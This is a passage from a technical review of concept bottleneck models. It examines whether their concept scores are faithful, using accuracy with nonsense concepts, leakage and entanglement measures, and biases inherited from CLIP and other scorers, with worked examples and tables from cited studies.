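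As an invented example, suppose the backbone has two features, and the best ordinary classifier gives them the weights (2, −3) for some class. A CBM with three nonsense concepts can reproduce it:

| Concept | Direction | Final-layer weight | Weight times direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| yeoxs | (1, 1) | −0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| qkfns | (1, −1) | 2.5 | (2.5, −2.5) |
| tihgu | (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Total | | | (2, −3) |

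For an image with features (3, 1), the ordinary classifier gives 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3. The concept scores are 4, 2 and 6, and the CBM gives −0.5 × 4 + 2.5 × 2, which is also 3. The two models give the same output for every other image too.

The weights (0, 3, −0.5) would also produce (2, −3). With those weights, "yeoxs" contributes nothing and "tihgu" lowers the total by 3, yet the prediction is the same. When a CBM has more concepts than features, many explanations fit the same classifier, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

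Training pushes Label-free CBM's scores towards CLIP's, so they aren't random. But the model could be just as accurate if that training had failed, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the training worked.

### When the argument weakens

The argument needs enough concepts. A CBM with only "yeoxs" could reproduce multiples of (1, 1) but never (2, −3). Srivastava and colleagues proved how the error shrinks as the number of random concepts grows. They assume that every entry of W_c is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and that the final layer can use all k concepts. If the ordinary classifier has weights w on d features, the expected squared error of the best copy is at most

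λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. The proof uses the fact that the k random directions span a random subspace of the feature space. By symmetry, this subspace contains on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of w, and the copy misses the rest.

The next table applies the formula to Label-free CBM's concept lists. The last column gives 1 − k/d, the factor by which the bound shrinks.

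| Dataset | Features (d) | Concepts (k) | 1 − k/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 128 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 824 | 0.20 |
| CUB | 512 | 211 | 0.59 |
| Places365 | 2,048 | 2,202 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 4,505 | 0 |

Only the two longest lists have enough concepts to copy the features exactly. The 2,500 random strings that Tapli and colleagues used also outnumber the 2,048 features of their backbone. On the shorter lists, the copy may still be better than the bound implies, because the bound assumes the features vary equally in all directions, and real features vary far less in most of them.

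The argument also assumes that the final layer can use all the concepts. Label-free CBM allows only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, so on ImageNet each class combines about 30 of the 4,505 directions. That is too few to reproduce an arbitrary classifier on 2,048 features. In the small example, a limit of one non-zero weight would rule out (2, −3), since none of the three directions is a multiple of it. Tapli and colleagues penalise large weights but don't report how many non-zero weights remain, so their 85 percent result doesn't show how accurate a model using nonsense words could be under Label-free CBM's limit.

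A CBM can be accurate without an exact copy, though. It only needs to give the right class the highest total score, and training can pick the 30 most useful directions out of thousands. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a sparse layer stops meaningless concepts from giving accurate predictions.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues ran such experiments by fixing how many concepts each class may use. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class. With C classes and k concepts,

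NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1{(W_F)_ij ≠ 0}

Each term in the second sum is 1 if class i gives concept j any weight and 0 if it doesn't. To reach a target average such as 5, they train the final layer with a gradually weaker penalty, take the version closest to the target, and delete its smallest weights until the average matches the target exactly.

The baseline has a concept layer with random, untrained weights, followed by the same kind of sparse final layer. Each table cell gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5, then the average accuracy over six NEC values from 5 to 30.

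| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6%, 77.5% | 84.1%, 85.4% | 88.6%, 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5%, 47.2% | 56.5%, 62.2% | 65.7%, 66.5% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0%, 39.6% | 52.9%, 62.2% | 59.7%, 62.7% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5%, 62.0% | 60.3%, 67.9% | 73.2%, 74.0% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4%, 40.1% | 31.4%, 52.7% | 60.4%, 66.0% |
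| CUB, network trained on birds | 68.9%, 73.4% | 53.5%, 69.1% | 75.8%, 75.8% |

In most rows, models with random concepts are far less accurate than those with named ones when each class can use only five concepts, but the gap shrinks as the limit rises. With the network trained on ImageNet, Label-free CBM leads the random layer by 19 points at an NEC of 5, but by only 6 points on average across the NEC values tested. It usually uses 25 to 35 weights per class, which is at the top of that range or just above it, so its lead there is probably smaller still.

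In the last row, random concepts beat Label-free CBM at both settings. The random layer had 512 units to choose from, compared with the 211 concepts on Label-free CBM's published list, which may account for some of the difference. The backbone had also already learned to separate the 200 species, so even random mixtures of its features contain a lot of information about the species. VLG-CBM's 75.8 percent looks less impressive beside the 68.9 percent that meaningless concepts reach with the same network. Accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, even at a low NEC, and each result needs a random baseline on the same backbone.

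### How the ranking changes

LaBo's published accuracy on ImageNet is 12 points higher than Label-free CBM's. When Srivastava and colleagues gave both models the same CLIP backbone and a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 5, Label-free CBM led by almost 29 points. LaBo stayed ahead on CUB. The published figures came from different backbones, so the limit on concepts explains only part of the reversal on ImageNet.

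LM4CV, which learns a small set of concept vectors and names each after the nearest phrase, did even worse than random concepts. On CUB, it reached 3.6 percent, against 25.4 percent for the random layer. But every class in LM4CV uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts in total, and five numbers can hardly separate 200 species. The random layer could use a different five for each species. LM4CV's low score therefore reflects the limits of a dense final layer more than the meaning of its concepts.

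Explanations often list only the five largest contributions, whatever the model's NEC. To check whether those five account for the prediction, Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB and deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49 percent of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81 percent of LaBo's. It changed only 0.12 percent of VLG-CBM's, as expected, because that model was already trained to use an average of five concepts per class. Listing five concepts for a Label-free CBM prediction can therefore leave out concepts that determine the prediction.

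Limiting the number of concepts doesn't make them true. When Srivastava and colleagues restricted LaBo to an NEC of 5, its top concepts for one bird photograph included a series of high, thin "peeps" and the claim that a yellow head is thought to be a sign of wisdom.

### Measuring leakage

If a concept has a meaningless name, such as "yeoxs", any information its score carries about the class is leakage. Leakage is harder to identify in real concepts because their scores can carry information about the class legitimately. In CelebA, where the task is to predict gender, a score for "bald" should carry some. A measure of leakage has to separate this from information that the concept itself wouldn't provide.

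Debole and colleagues do so by comparing the model's scores with human labels:

1. They rank the concepts by how strongly the human labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest.
2. They take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the class, one from the human labels and one from the model's scores.
3. They subtract the F1 of the classifier trained on human labels from the F1 of the other. The difference is gap_ℓ.
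4. They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, the full number of concepts.

The leakage score averages the gaps, counting negative ones as zero:

LEAK = (1 / (k Z)) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers trained on human labels, so the leakage score can be at most 1. Suppose there are three concepts, and the human labels give F1 values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as concepts are added, while the model's scores give 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.18. Dividing that average by Z (0.33) gives a leakage score of 0.55. The model's scores for the least relevant concepts predict the class much better than those concepts should.

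The April 2025 version of the study gives these scores:

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all human labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CBM trained on LLaVA's answers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Training on human labels evidently doesn't prevent leakage. The model still produces graded scores, which can hold more information than yes-or-no labels. On CelebA, every model's scores predicted gender better than the human labels did, even with all 39 concepts included. Some of the information about gender in those scores must have come from outside the listed attributes.

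Low leakage isn't always a good sign either. VLG-CBM hardly leaks on Shapes3d, but it also detects the red pill poorly, so its concept scores contain little information about the class.

The scores on CUB are probably low because every image of a species has the same concept labels. A classifier trained on those labels identifies species very well, so a model's concept scores can add little, and this measure counts only what they add. Even Label-free CBM gets 0.01 on CUB, despite its poor concept scores.

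A measure of entanglement reveals more of the problem on CUB. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the human label for each concept from all of the CBM's concept scores. They then check which scores the forest relied on. The result is 1 if each score helps predict only one concept and 0 if each helps equally with all of them. On CUB, the CBM with human labels gets 0.75 and VLG-CBM 0.60, but Label-free CBM gets only 0.19 and LaBo 0.18. On CelebA, "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the most entangled concepts in the CBM trained on LLaVA's answers, perhaps because both are closely tied to gender.

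Debole and colleagues suspect that long concept lists make the problem worse. LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM all classified birds less accurately with the 112 human-made concepts than in their original papers, where they could use many more. Extra concepts may help mainly by letting more information about the class through the bottleneck, whether or not they mean anything.

### Checking a list before training

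Tapli and colleagues propose several repairs under the name CBM-Suite, and one of them tests a concept list before anyone trains a model on it. A vision-language model scores every image on every concept. After rescaling the scores, the method applies a softmax to the 100 highest for each image and computes the entropy of the resulting shares p_j:

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

If all 100 concepts fit an image equally well, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.61, and it is lower if a few concepts stand out. Tapli and colleagues take a low average entropy as a sign of a suitable list, since a good explanation should need only a few concepts. They ran the test with several vision-language models, including CLIP and the newer SAIL. The relevant lists came from GPT-3, except on CUB, where they used the human-made attributes.

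| Concept list | ImageNet100: SAIL, CLIP | CUB: SAIL, CLIP | Places365: SAIL, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66, 4.48 | 4.31, 4.46 | 3.08, 4.48 |
| Roman law | 4.50, 4.48 | 4.49, 4.42 | 4.51, 4.47 |
| Random strings | 4.57, 4.56 | 4.55, 4.54 | 4.57, 4.56 |

SAIL separates the relevant lists from the others, most clearly on ImageNet100 and Places365, but CLIP does not. CLIP scores the Roman law list level with the relevant one on ImageNet100 and slightly higher on the other two datasets. By this measure, "mancipatio" and "ecclesiastical" would suit photographs of birds better than wing colours do. Most of these methods use CLIP as the scorer, and its figures don't support Tapli and colleagues' claim that the separation is clear across all the models they tried.

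They also tried the measure as a filter. They mixed CUB's attributes with random strings, which made up a quarter of the list, and removed the concepts whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random strings made up 17.9 percent of the removed concepts, against 13.7 percent when they removed concepts at random. The improvement is small, and the baseline is puzzling because random removal should pick random strings about 25 percent of the time.

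### A non-linear concept layer

CBM-Suite's answer to the collapse of the two matrices is to put a non-linear step into the concept layer. It uses two matrices there instead of one, with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces every negative number with zero:

concept scores = W_2 ReLU(W_1 z)

W_1 can no longer merge with the matrices after it, and the choice of words now affected accuracy. On ImageNet100, accuracy was about 25 points lower with random strings than with GPT-3's concepts, and it varied more between training runs. In the linear version, using random strings had barely changed accuracy.

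Yet a model that gets about 85 percent with the sensible list still gets roughly 60 percent with random strings, where guessing among a hundred classes would give 1 percent. The position of the ReLU helps to explain this. The class totals are now

W_F W_2 ReLU(W_1 z)

There is no nonlinearity between W_2 and W_F, so they still multiply into one matrix. If there are enough concepts, the final layer can still use any linear combination of the ReLU outputs. Those outputs were trained to predict SAIL's scores for the words on the list. SAIL places even a nonsense string closer to some photographs than to others, so the outputs can keep much of the information about the class. The experiment shows that accuracy now depends more on the list, but it doesn't show that each score measures the concept it is named after.

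### Learning from a classifier without concepts

The ReLU also lowers accuracy. With the sensible list on ImageNet100, the linear CBM reached 88.0 percent and the non-linear one 82.3 percent. To recover some of the lost accuracy, CBM-Suite uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The teacher is a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone's features. The CBM's final layer learns the correct classes, while an extra loss term penalises differences between its predictions and the teacher's.

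Distillation raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3 to 85.5 percent, about a third of the way to the teacher's 91.3, and on Places365 from 33.6 to 35.4 percent, compared with the teacher's 47.3. Changing the backbone raised accuracy much more. With Perception Encoder, a newer image model, and scores from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, the CBM reached 96.1 percent on ImageNet100, just below its teacher's 96.6.

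Distillation changes only the final layer, so it can't put new information into the concept scores. But the teacher doesn't use concepts, and imitating it may lead the final layer to rely on any leaked information already in the scores. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled models still need to be tested for leakage.

### Does non-linearity prevent leakage?

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models classify news articles as sports, music, food or technology from an abstract and a photograph. Claude, a language model, wrote the 195 concepts. CLIP scored the photographs, a sentence encoder scored the abstracts, and the sum of the two scores served as the true value of each concept.

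They measure leakage with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. For a concept with true value c, predicted score ĉ and class y, the leakage is

max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anything else is known. If the true value of a concept removes 10 percent of that uncertainty and the predicted score removes 35 percent, the leakage is 0.25.

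f-CBM differs from the usual design in two ways. Its final layer is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which replaces each weight with a learned curve, so doubling a concept score need not double its contribution. The curves still add up to a total for each class, and a person can plot them. Training also includes a loss that penalises leakage directly by pushing the information in each predicted score towards the information in the true value.

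Replacing the linear final layer with curves lowered leakage by 30 percent, from 0.208 to 0.145, and halved the error in the concept scores. Adding the leakage loss lowered leakage by 73 percent, from 0.279 to 0.075. Each comparison appears to average over models with and without the other change, since both pairs of figures have the same mean. Accuracy stayed near 98 percent throughout.

Non-linearity reduces leakage, but most of it remains without a loss that targets it. Moreau and colleagues suggest that a linear layer is too limited for the task, so training compensates by putting extra information into the scores. Using curves makes this less necessary, but the model can still be accurate with nonsense concepts. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can also learn straight lines, so it could still reproduce the classifier (2, −3) from "yeoxs" and "qkfns".

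The scores for the concept "athletic performance" are an example of leakage. Early in training, they were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also differed clearly between food, music and technology articles, though nothing about athletics explains those differences. Later in training, the scores for those three classes nearly merged.

The leakage loss assumes that CLIP and the sentence encoder are correct, so it can't detect their errors. If CLIP gives higher scores for "athletic performance" to food photographs than to gadget photographs, the loss treats that difference as part of the concept.

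### Testing whether the names matter

Another test is to intervene by replacing a concept's predicted score with its true value. This should help if the score carries only the concept's meaning. If the model depends on information leaked through the score, overwriting the score removes that information and may make the model worse. Moreau and colleagues replaced scores one concept at a time. Accuracy rose steadily for f-CBM, hardly moved for their adaptation of Label-free CBM, and fell for CT-CBM, which uses a residual during training and removes it afterwards.

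*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added a useful control. Its model, MM-CBM, uses one concept layer to score the image and another to score the class name on the same concepts, instead of a final layer with a fixed set of weights. For each class, the model sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up the five largest products after scaling.

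For each test image, Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts that an object detector had marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 percent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 83.2 percent on CUB. When they shuffled the labels, so that each image had the same number of raised scores but on the wrong concepts, accuracy was 81.1 percent on ImageNet and only 53.5 percent on CUB. The difference between the correct and shuffled labels shows that the concept names were not interchangeable.

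The gain from the correct labels is less convincing than the control because the detector, like VLG-CBM's, searches each image only for concepts listed for its true class. Raising those scores therefore gives the model strong information about the correct class. The test shows that the scores are tied to the classes their names describe. Showing that they are tied to what is in the image would require labels from people, or from a detector that searches for every concept.

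With a CLIP backbone and five concepts, MM-CBM reached 70.5 percent on ImageNet, well above VLG-CBM's 59.7, and 58.8 percent on CUB, slightly below VLG-CBM's 60.4. But MM-CBM can choose a different five concepts for every image, while VLG-CBM uses the same concepts for a class in every image, an average of five per class. Over a whole dataset, a class in MM-CBM can therefore use many more than five concepts, so an equal NEC doesn't limit both models equally.

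## Which biases pass from the pretrained models into the concepts?

An error is an inherited bias only if it comes from the pretrained model and not from the task's own data. Suppose a CBM gives men high scores for "wearing necktie" even when the photograph shows no tie. CLIP may have learned from the internet that men wear ties. But the CBM could also make this error if most men in the task's training photographs wore ties, so that it learned to recognise a man in a suit instead of a tie.

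To tell whether a bias comes from the pretrained model that scores the concepts or from the data and training, a researcher can swap that scorer and keep everything else the same, including the images, class labels, backbone and training procedure. If the bias is inherited, the errors should change with the swap, and each finished CBM should repeat the errors of its own scorer. If the errors stay the same, the bias comes from the data or the training. To test the concept list, the researcher would swap the language model that wrote it and keep the scorer.

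A swap of this kind gives direct evidence. Most of the evidence so far is indirect, because either the models differ in other ways too, or the study finds a bias in the pretrained model without checking whether it passes into a CBM.

### What people usually write about a class

A language model given only a class name returns what people usually write about it, including typical surroundings and people. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a task about people. They used 20,792 photographs from the ImSitu dataset, showing people doing 200 activities such as frying and pedaling. For each activity, they gave GPT-3 the same three requests that Label-free CBM uses.

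Filtering for length and similarity left 1,976 phrases, mostly objects and places such as "kettle" and "beach". The requests never mentioned men or women, but the list included "a midwife", "a surgeon" and "a necktie".

Tong and colleagues trained the CBM to predict the person's gender instead of the activity, to find out which phrases were linked to gender. The phrases with the largest weights for men included "a football", "a surgeon" and "usually done with force". Those for women included "a nurse", "a blouse" and "a receptionist desk". Some phrases, such as "clay" for men and "a goal" for women, had no obvious connection with gender.

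GPT-3 supplied these phrases, but the weights also depend on CLIP's scores and on the photographs. If most nurses in ImSitu are women, "a nurse" will help predict that a person is a woman, whatever GPT-3 has learned about nurses. Removing the 46 phrases that a language model rated most biased and retraining the CBM did not make it fairer, so the obviously gendered phrases can't be the only source of bias.

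Cagliyan and colleagues argue more broadly that concept lists written from class names can overemphasise the meaning of the name and miss cues in the images, because the concepts are chosen without using the dataset. They don't test this by comparing lists from different sources. Oikarinen and colleagues did replace GPT-3 with ConceptNet as the source of concepts, but they measured accuracy, not stereotypes.

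The concept lists are direct evidence that language models add surroundings and gendered occupations, but there is only indirect evidence that these phrases bias a CBM's predictions. There is no test of whether the bias changes when the language model is changed and the scorer stays the same.

### Which concepts get mixed up

The concept scores offer better evidence, because Debole and colleagues gave all their models the same concept list. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they found that different scorers mixed up different concepts.

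| Source of the labels or scores | Model | Most entangled concepts | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | CBM with all human labels | Not listed | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA | CBM trained on its answers | "goatee", "wearing lipstick" | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CLIP | LaBo | "goatee", "no beard", "smiling" | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | Label-free CBM | "goatee", "no beard", "smiling" | 0.29 | 0.17 |
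| Grounding DINO | VLG-CBM | Several, especially "gray hair" and "pale skin" | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Disentanglement, the measure from the previous section, is 1 when each score helps to predict only one concept. It can be low even when the scores are accurate, because some concepts are correlated in the data. People with goatees rarely wear lipstick, for example, so an accurate score for one concept also helps to predict the other.

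The impurity column allows for this by comparing two random forests. Debole and colleagues trained one to predict each human label from all the human labels, and the other to predict it from the model's scores. Impurity is 0 if the two forests rely on the same concepts and 1 if the concepts they rely on don't match at all. The models differ much less in impurity than in disentanglement, and even the CBM trained on human labels has an impurity of 0.13. Much of the difference in disentanglement may therefore have causes other than extra correlations from the scorer.

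LaBo and Label-free CBM mix up the same three concepts, even though only one of them trains an extractor. Both use CLIP's image encoder and its scores, so either could cause the shared pattern. The scores seem the more likely cause, because VLG-CBM also used a CLIP image encoder here but got its labels from Grounding DINO, and it mixed up different concepts.

The models in this comparison also differed in other ways, though. VLG-CBM learned from yes-or-no labels instead of graded scores, sometimes trained on cropped images, and had extra layers between the backbone and the concept scores. Debole and colleagues also examined only the training run of each model that predicted gender best. Another run might have produced a different pattern, so this evidence is indirect.

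The CBM trained on LLaVA's answers is easier to compare with the one trained on human labels, because both fine-tuned the same kind of backbone with the same learning rate and number of training rounds. Their final layers were trained differently, but those layers come after the concept scores and don't affect the disentanglement measurement. Replacing human labels with LLaVA's answers lowered disentanglement from 0.74 to 0.39, which is close to direct evidence that a scorer's errors reach the concepts.

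But LLaVA's errors may come partly from its prompts, which gave the class (in CelebA, the person's gender) before the question about lipstick or a goatee, the two most entangled concepts. LLaVA may have combined the gender in the prompt with a stereotype learned in training. Asking the same questions without the class name would show how much the prompt and the training each contributed.

### When expectations override the image

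A model that answers questions about images can also rely on its expectations when the image contradicts them. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such models an image and a sentence with a missing word. In one example, the missing word is what some women are playing on a beach. A model may fill in "volleyball" from the text alone, but the photograph shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball.

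Fang and colleagues looked at cases where the model's answer from the text alone was wrong. They called a case biased if the model kept that answer after receiving the image, and unbiased if it corrected the answer. They then asked simple questions about the same photographs:

| Model | Finds the right object: biased, unbiased cases | Rejects the misleading description: biased, unbiased cases |
|---|---|---|
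| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9%, 98.7% | 16.1%, 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1%, 78.2% | 25.6%, 57.6% |
| OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4%, 93.9% | 25.0%, 52.7% |
| OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8%, 95.4% | 29.7%, 61.1% |

In the biased cases, the models usually answered correctly that the photograph showed soccer. They did much worse on questions such as "Are the women playing volleyball?", where the right answer was no. So a model can detect the right object and still answer yes to a false description that sounds likely.

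Across five models and 2,839 examples, a stronger preference for the wrong word in the text-only setting correlated with more mistakes once the image was added. This is indirect evidence about CBMs, because filling in a word differs from labelling concepts. But the misleading questions closely resemble the ones Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA. A CBM trained on such answers could learn to label a man in a suit as having a tie because a tie is expected.

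### Random and systematic errors

The damage from wrong labels depends on who or what they affect. In an invented dataset of 500 men and 500 women, 200 of the men (40 percent) and 20 of the women (4 percent) wear ties, a gap of 36 percentage points.

Two scorers label the photographs, and each makes 100 errors. One flips 10 percent of the labels at random. Among the men, it misses 20 ties and adds 30 that aren't there, so it labels 210 men as wearing a tie. Among the women, it misses 2 ties and adds 48, so it labels 66 women as wearing one. The other scorer finds every tie but also labels 100 men without ties as wearing one.

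| Labels | Men with a tie | Women with a tie | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 200 (40%) | 20 (4%) | 36 points |
| Random errors | 210 (42%) | 66 (13.2%) | 28.8 points |
| Ties added to men | 300 (60%) | 20 (4%) | 56 points |

Both scorers are 90 percent accurate, but random errors shrink the gap and systematic errors widen it. If a CBM learned from the systematic labels, "tie" would partly mean "man". Its explanations would look reasonable for most photographs, but a third of the men it described as wearing a tie would not be wearing one.

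Label-free CBM's filter for poorly learned concepts can't detect this, because it measures the layer's similarity to CLIP's scores, not to the true labels. If CLIP's scores were the systematic labels in the example, a layer that copied them exactly would have a similarity of 1. A layer that detected only the real ties would get about 0.82 under the same formula, so it would score lower despite being correct. Both would pass the filter's cut-off of 0.45.

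Counting errors against human labels separately for men and women would reveal the problem. The systematic scorer wrongly assigns a tie to 100 of the 300 men without one and to none of the 480 women without one, a difference that overall accuracy would not show.

### When training can recover from wrong labels

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) worked out when wrong labels lead to wrong concepts. They call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as a layer of its kind can. They assume a linear layer trained with a standard loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Let f(x) be an image's features, c*(x) the true label for a concept, c̃(x) the scorer's label, and ĉ(x) the trained layer's score.

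Training on the scorer's labels reaches its best result when the remaining differences between ĉ and c̃ are unrelated to every feature:

E[(ĉ(x) − c̃(x)) f(x)] = 0

Here E is the average over all images. For the layer to be the best one for the true labels too, the same must hold with c* in place of c̃. That expression splits into two parts:

E[(ĉ − c*) f] = E[(ĉ − c̃) f] + E[(c̃ − c*) f]

Training makes the first term on the right zero. The remaining term is the average product of the scorer's errors, c̃ − c*, and the features. It is zero if the scorer makes no errors or if its errors are unrelated to the features.

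In the tie example, suppose a feature is +1 for men and −1 for women. The systematic scorer adds 100 ties to men, so the average of the error times the feature is 100/1000, or 0.1. The random scorer adds a net 10 ties to men and 46 to women, so the average is (10 − 46)/1000, or −0.036. Random flips don't meet the condition exactly either, because most people in the example wear no tie, so a flip is more likely to add a tie than to remove one, especially among the women.

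Randomly flipping concept labels does little harm in practice. If a concept is present with probability p, flipping 10 percent of the labels at random changes this to 0.1 + 0.8p. The probabilities move towards 0.5, but they stay in the same order and on the same side of 0.5. The scores for a concept such as "tie" therefore become less certain, but they don't start tracking something else.

### Swapping the scorer

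Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a set of computer-generated images whose true concepts are known. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, and the task is to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. They trained Label-free CBM on scores from CLIP, on scores from DINOv3 (here used with text vectors for the concepts), and on true labels with 25 percent random errors. They also trained VLG-CBM on Grounding DINO's labels.

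One measure of class accuracy used the usual final layer, trained on the model's own concept scores. The other used a fixed classifier that applied the best rule for predicting classes from true concepts. This classifier works well only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the labels | Concept accuracy on the source's labels | Concept accuracy on the true labels | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
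|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The model trained on random errors largely recovered the true concepts. A quarter of its training labels were wrong, so it agreed with only 75 percent of them, as it should. The model trained on CLIP's scores agreed with CLIP more often than with the truth. Classification accuracy did not reveal this difference, because the trained final layer classified nearly every image correctly whichever scorer was used.

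Of the comparisons in these studies, replacing CLIP with DINOv3 as the scorer comes closest to the test for inheritance, because the images, backbone and training method appear to stay the same. The change raised accuracy with the fixed rule from 54 to 78 percent, but raised concept accuracy by only two points. This is direct evidence that the concepts depend on the scorer, though it would be stronger if Schmalwasser and colleagues had shown, concept by concept, that each CBM made the same mistakes as its scorer.

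Grounding DINO's CBM had the best concept accuracy of the three models with a pretrained scorer, but with the fixed rule it did barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the detector often missed concepts that were present. Since most concepts are absent from any one image, a model can get a high concept accuracy by nearly always predicting "absent", but those predictions are useless for telling 36 classes apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the missed concepts to the plain white backgrounds and geometric shapes, which differ from the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on. Debole and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the poor labels on Shapes3d.

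The detector did label "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. An average can hide large differences between concepts, so anyone checking a scorer would need to look at each concept separately.

### Measuring systematic errors

To detect systematic errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the average size of the scorer's errors for each concept and the correlation between those errors and each of the backbone's features. A concept is at risk when both are large. Both measurements require true concept labels for at least a sample of images.

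On Elements, the errors of all three scorers were clearly correlated with the features, while randomly flipped labels showed no such pattern. The results were the same for the first 50 concepts on the CUB birds. CUB's species-wide labels may contribute to this. If a scorer correctly marks a female as lacking the male's red head, this counts as an error, and such errors will correlate with species.

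The correlation alone is a poor guide to which scorer to use. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion because its average correlation was 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the order was reversed with the fixed rule, with DINOv3 at 78 percent, CLIP at 54 and Grounding DINO at 4. The differences in correlation are small, and a scorer that misses most concepts can do great damage even if its errors are slightly less systematic.

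### Concept examples from another dataset

Post-hoc CBM can learn each concept from labelled example images instead of using a vision-language model. These examples can introduce their own bias if they look different from the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concepts such as "striped" on abstract patterns and applied them to the objects in Elements. Average concept accuracy was 98 percent on the patterns and 77 percent on the objects. The trained final layer still classified every object correctly, but the fixed rule classified only 21 percent correctly.

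They use a known result from learning theory to limit how large the error on the task's images can be:

error on the task ≤ error on the examples + d/2 + Ω + λ

The term d measures how much the two sets of images differ. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the error that the best single rule for both sets would still make. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that the concept means the same thing in both sets, which makes λ small.

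To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from the backbone's features. If it is wrong on a share ε of the images, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, it is wrong half the time and d is 0. If it is wrong on only 5 percent of images, d is 1.8, which adds 0.9 to the limit. The error rate can't exceed 1, so a limit that high barely narrows down the actual error. The limit is more useful for ranking sets of examples, which requires no concept labels for the task's images.

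The ranking worked well in their tests. The correlation between d and the loss of concept accuracy on a new set of images was above 0.9 on Elements, and above 0.85 when they moved concepts between CUB and Broden, a general collection of images with labelled concepts.

The test with CUB and Broden has two weaknesses. The images with a concept came from one collection and those without it from the other, so a concept classifier could succeed by learning to tell the collections apart. This may have exaggerated the loss. Schmalwasser and colleagues also had to match words that don't mean quite the same thing, such as "upperparts" in CUB and "body" in Broden, so λ may not be small. A user who matches concepts by name could get a low d and still have the wrong concept.

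### Stereotypes in CLIP's scores

CLIP's unequal treatment of groups is well documented. Besides the tests by Radford and colleagues, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers searched a set of photographs with phrases that didn't mention gender. About 64% of the images CLIP returned showed men. Judging how much of this comes from CLIP requires knowing what share of the full set showed men.

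*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which CLIP matched photographs of female astronauts more closely with a caption about a smiling housewife than with one about an astronaut. In another study it cites, CLIP was more likely to associate darker-skinned people with non-human categories.

These findings apply most directly to methods like LaBo, which uses CLIP's similarities as its concept scores. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) proposes measuring gender associations with the same kind of similarity. If CLIP gives images of women a lower similarity to "astronaut" than images of men in the same spacesuit, a LaBo model that includes "astronaut" as a concept has the same bias in its concept score. An experiment is needed only to find out whether the bias changes the predictions, since the final layer may give "astronaut" little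 weight or offset the bias with other concepts.

Label-free CBM is trained to reproduce CLIP's scores, which pushes it to learn the same associations. It may still miss some of them, because its backbone can have different features from CLIP's and it never matches the scores exactly.

### Does a biased CLIP make a biased classifier?

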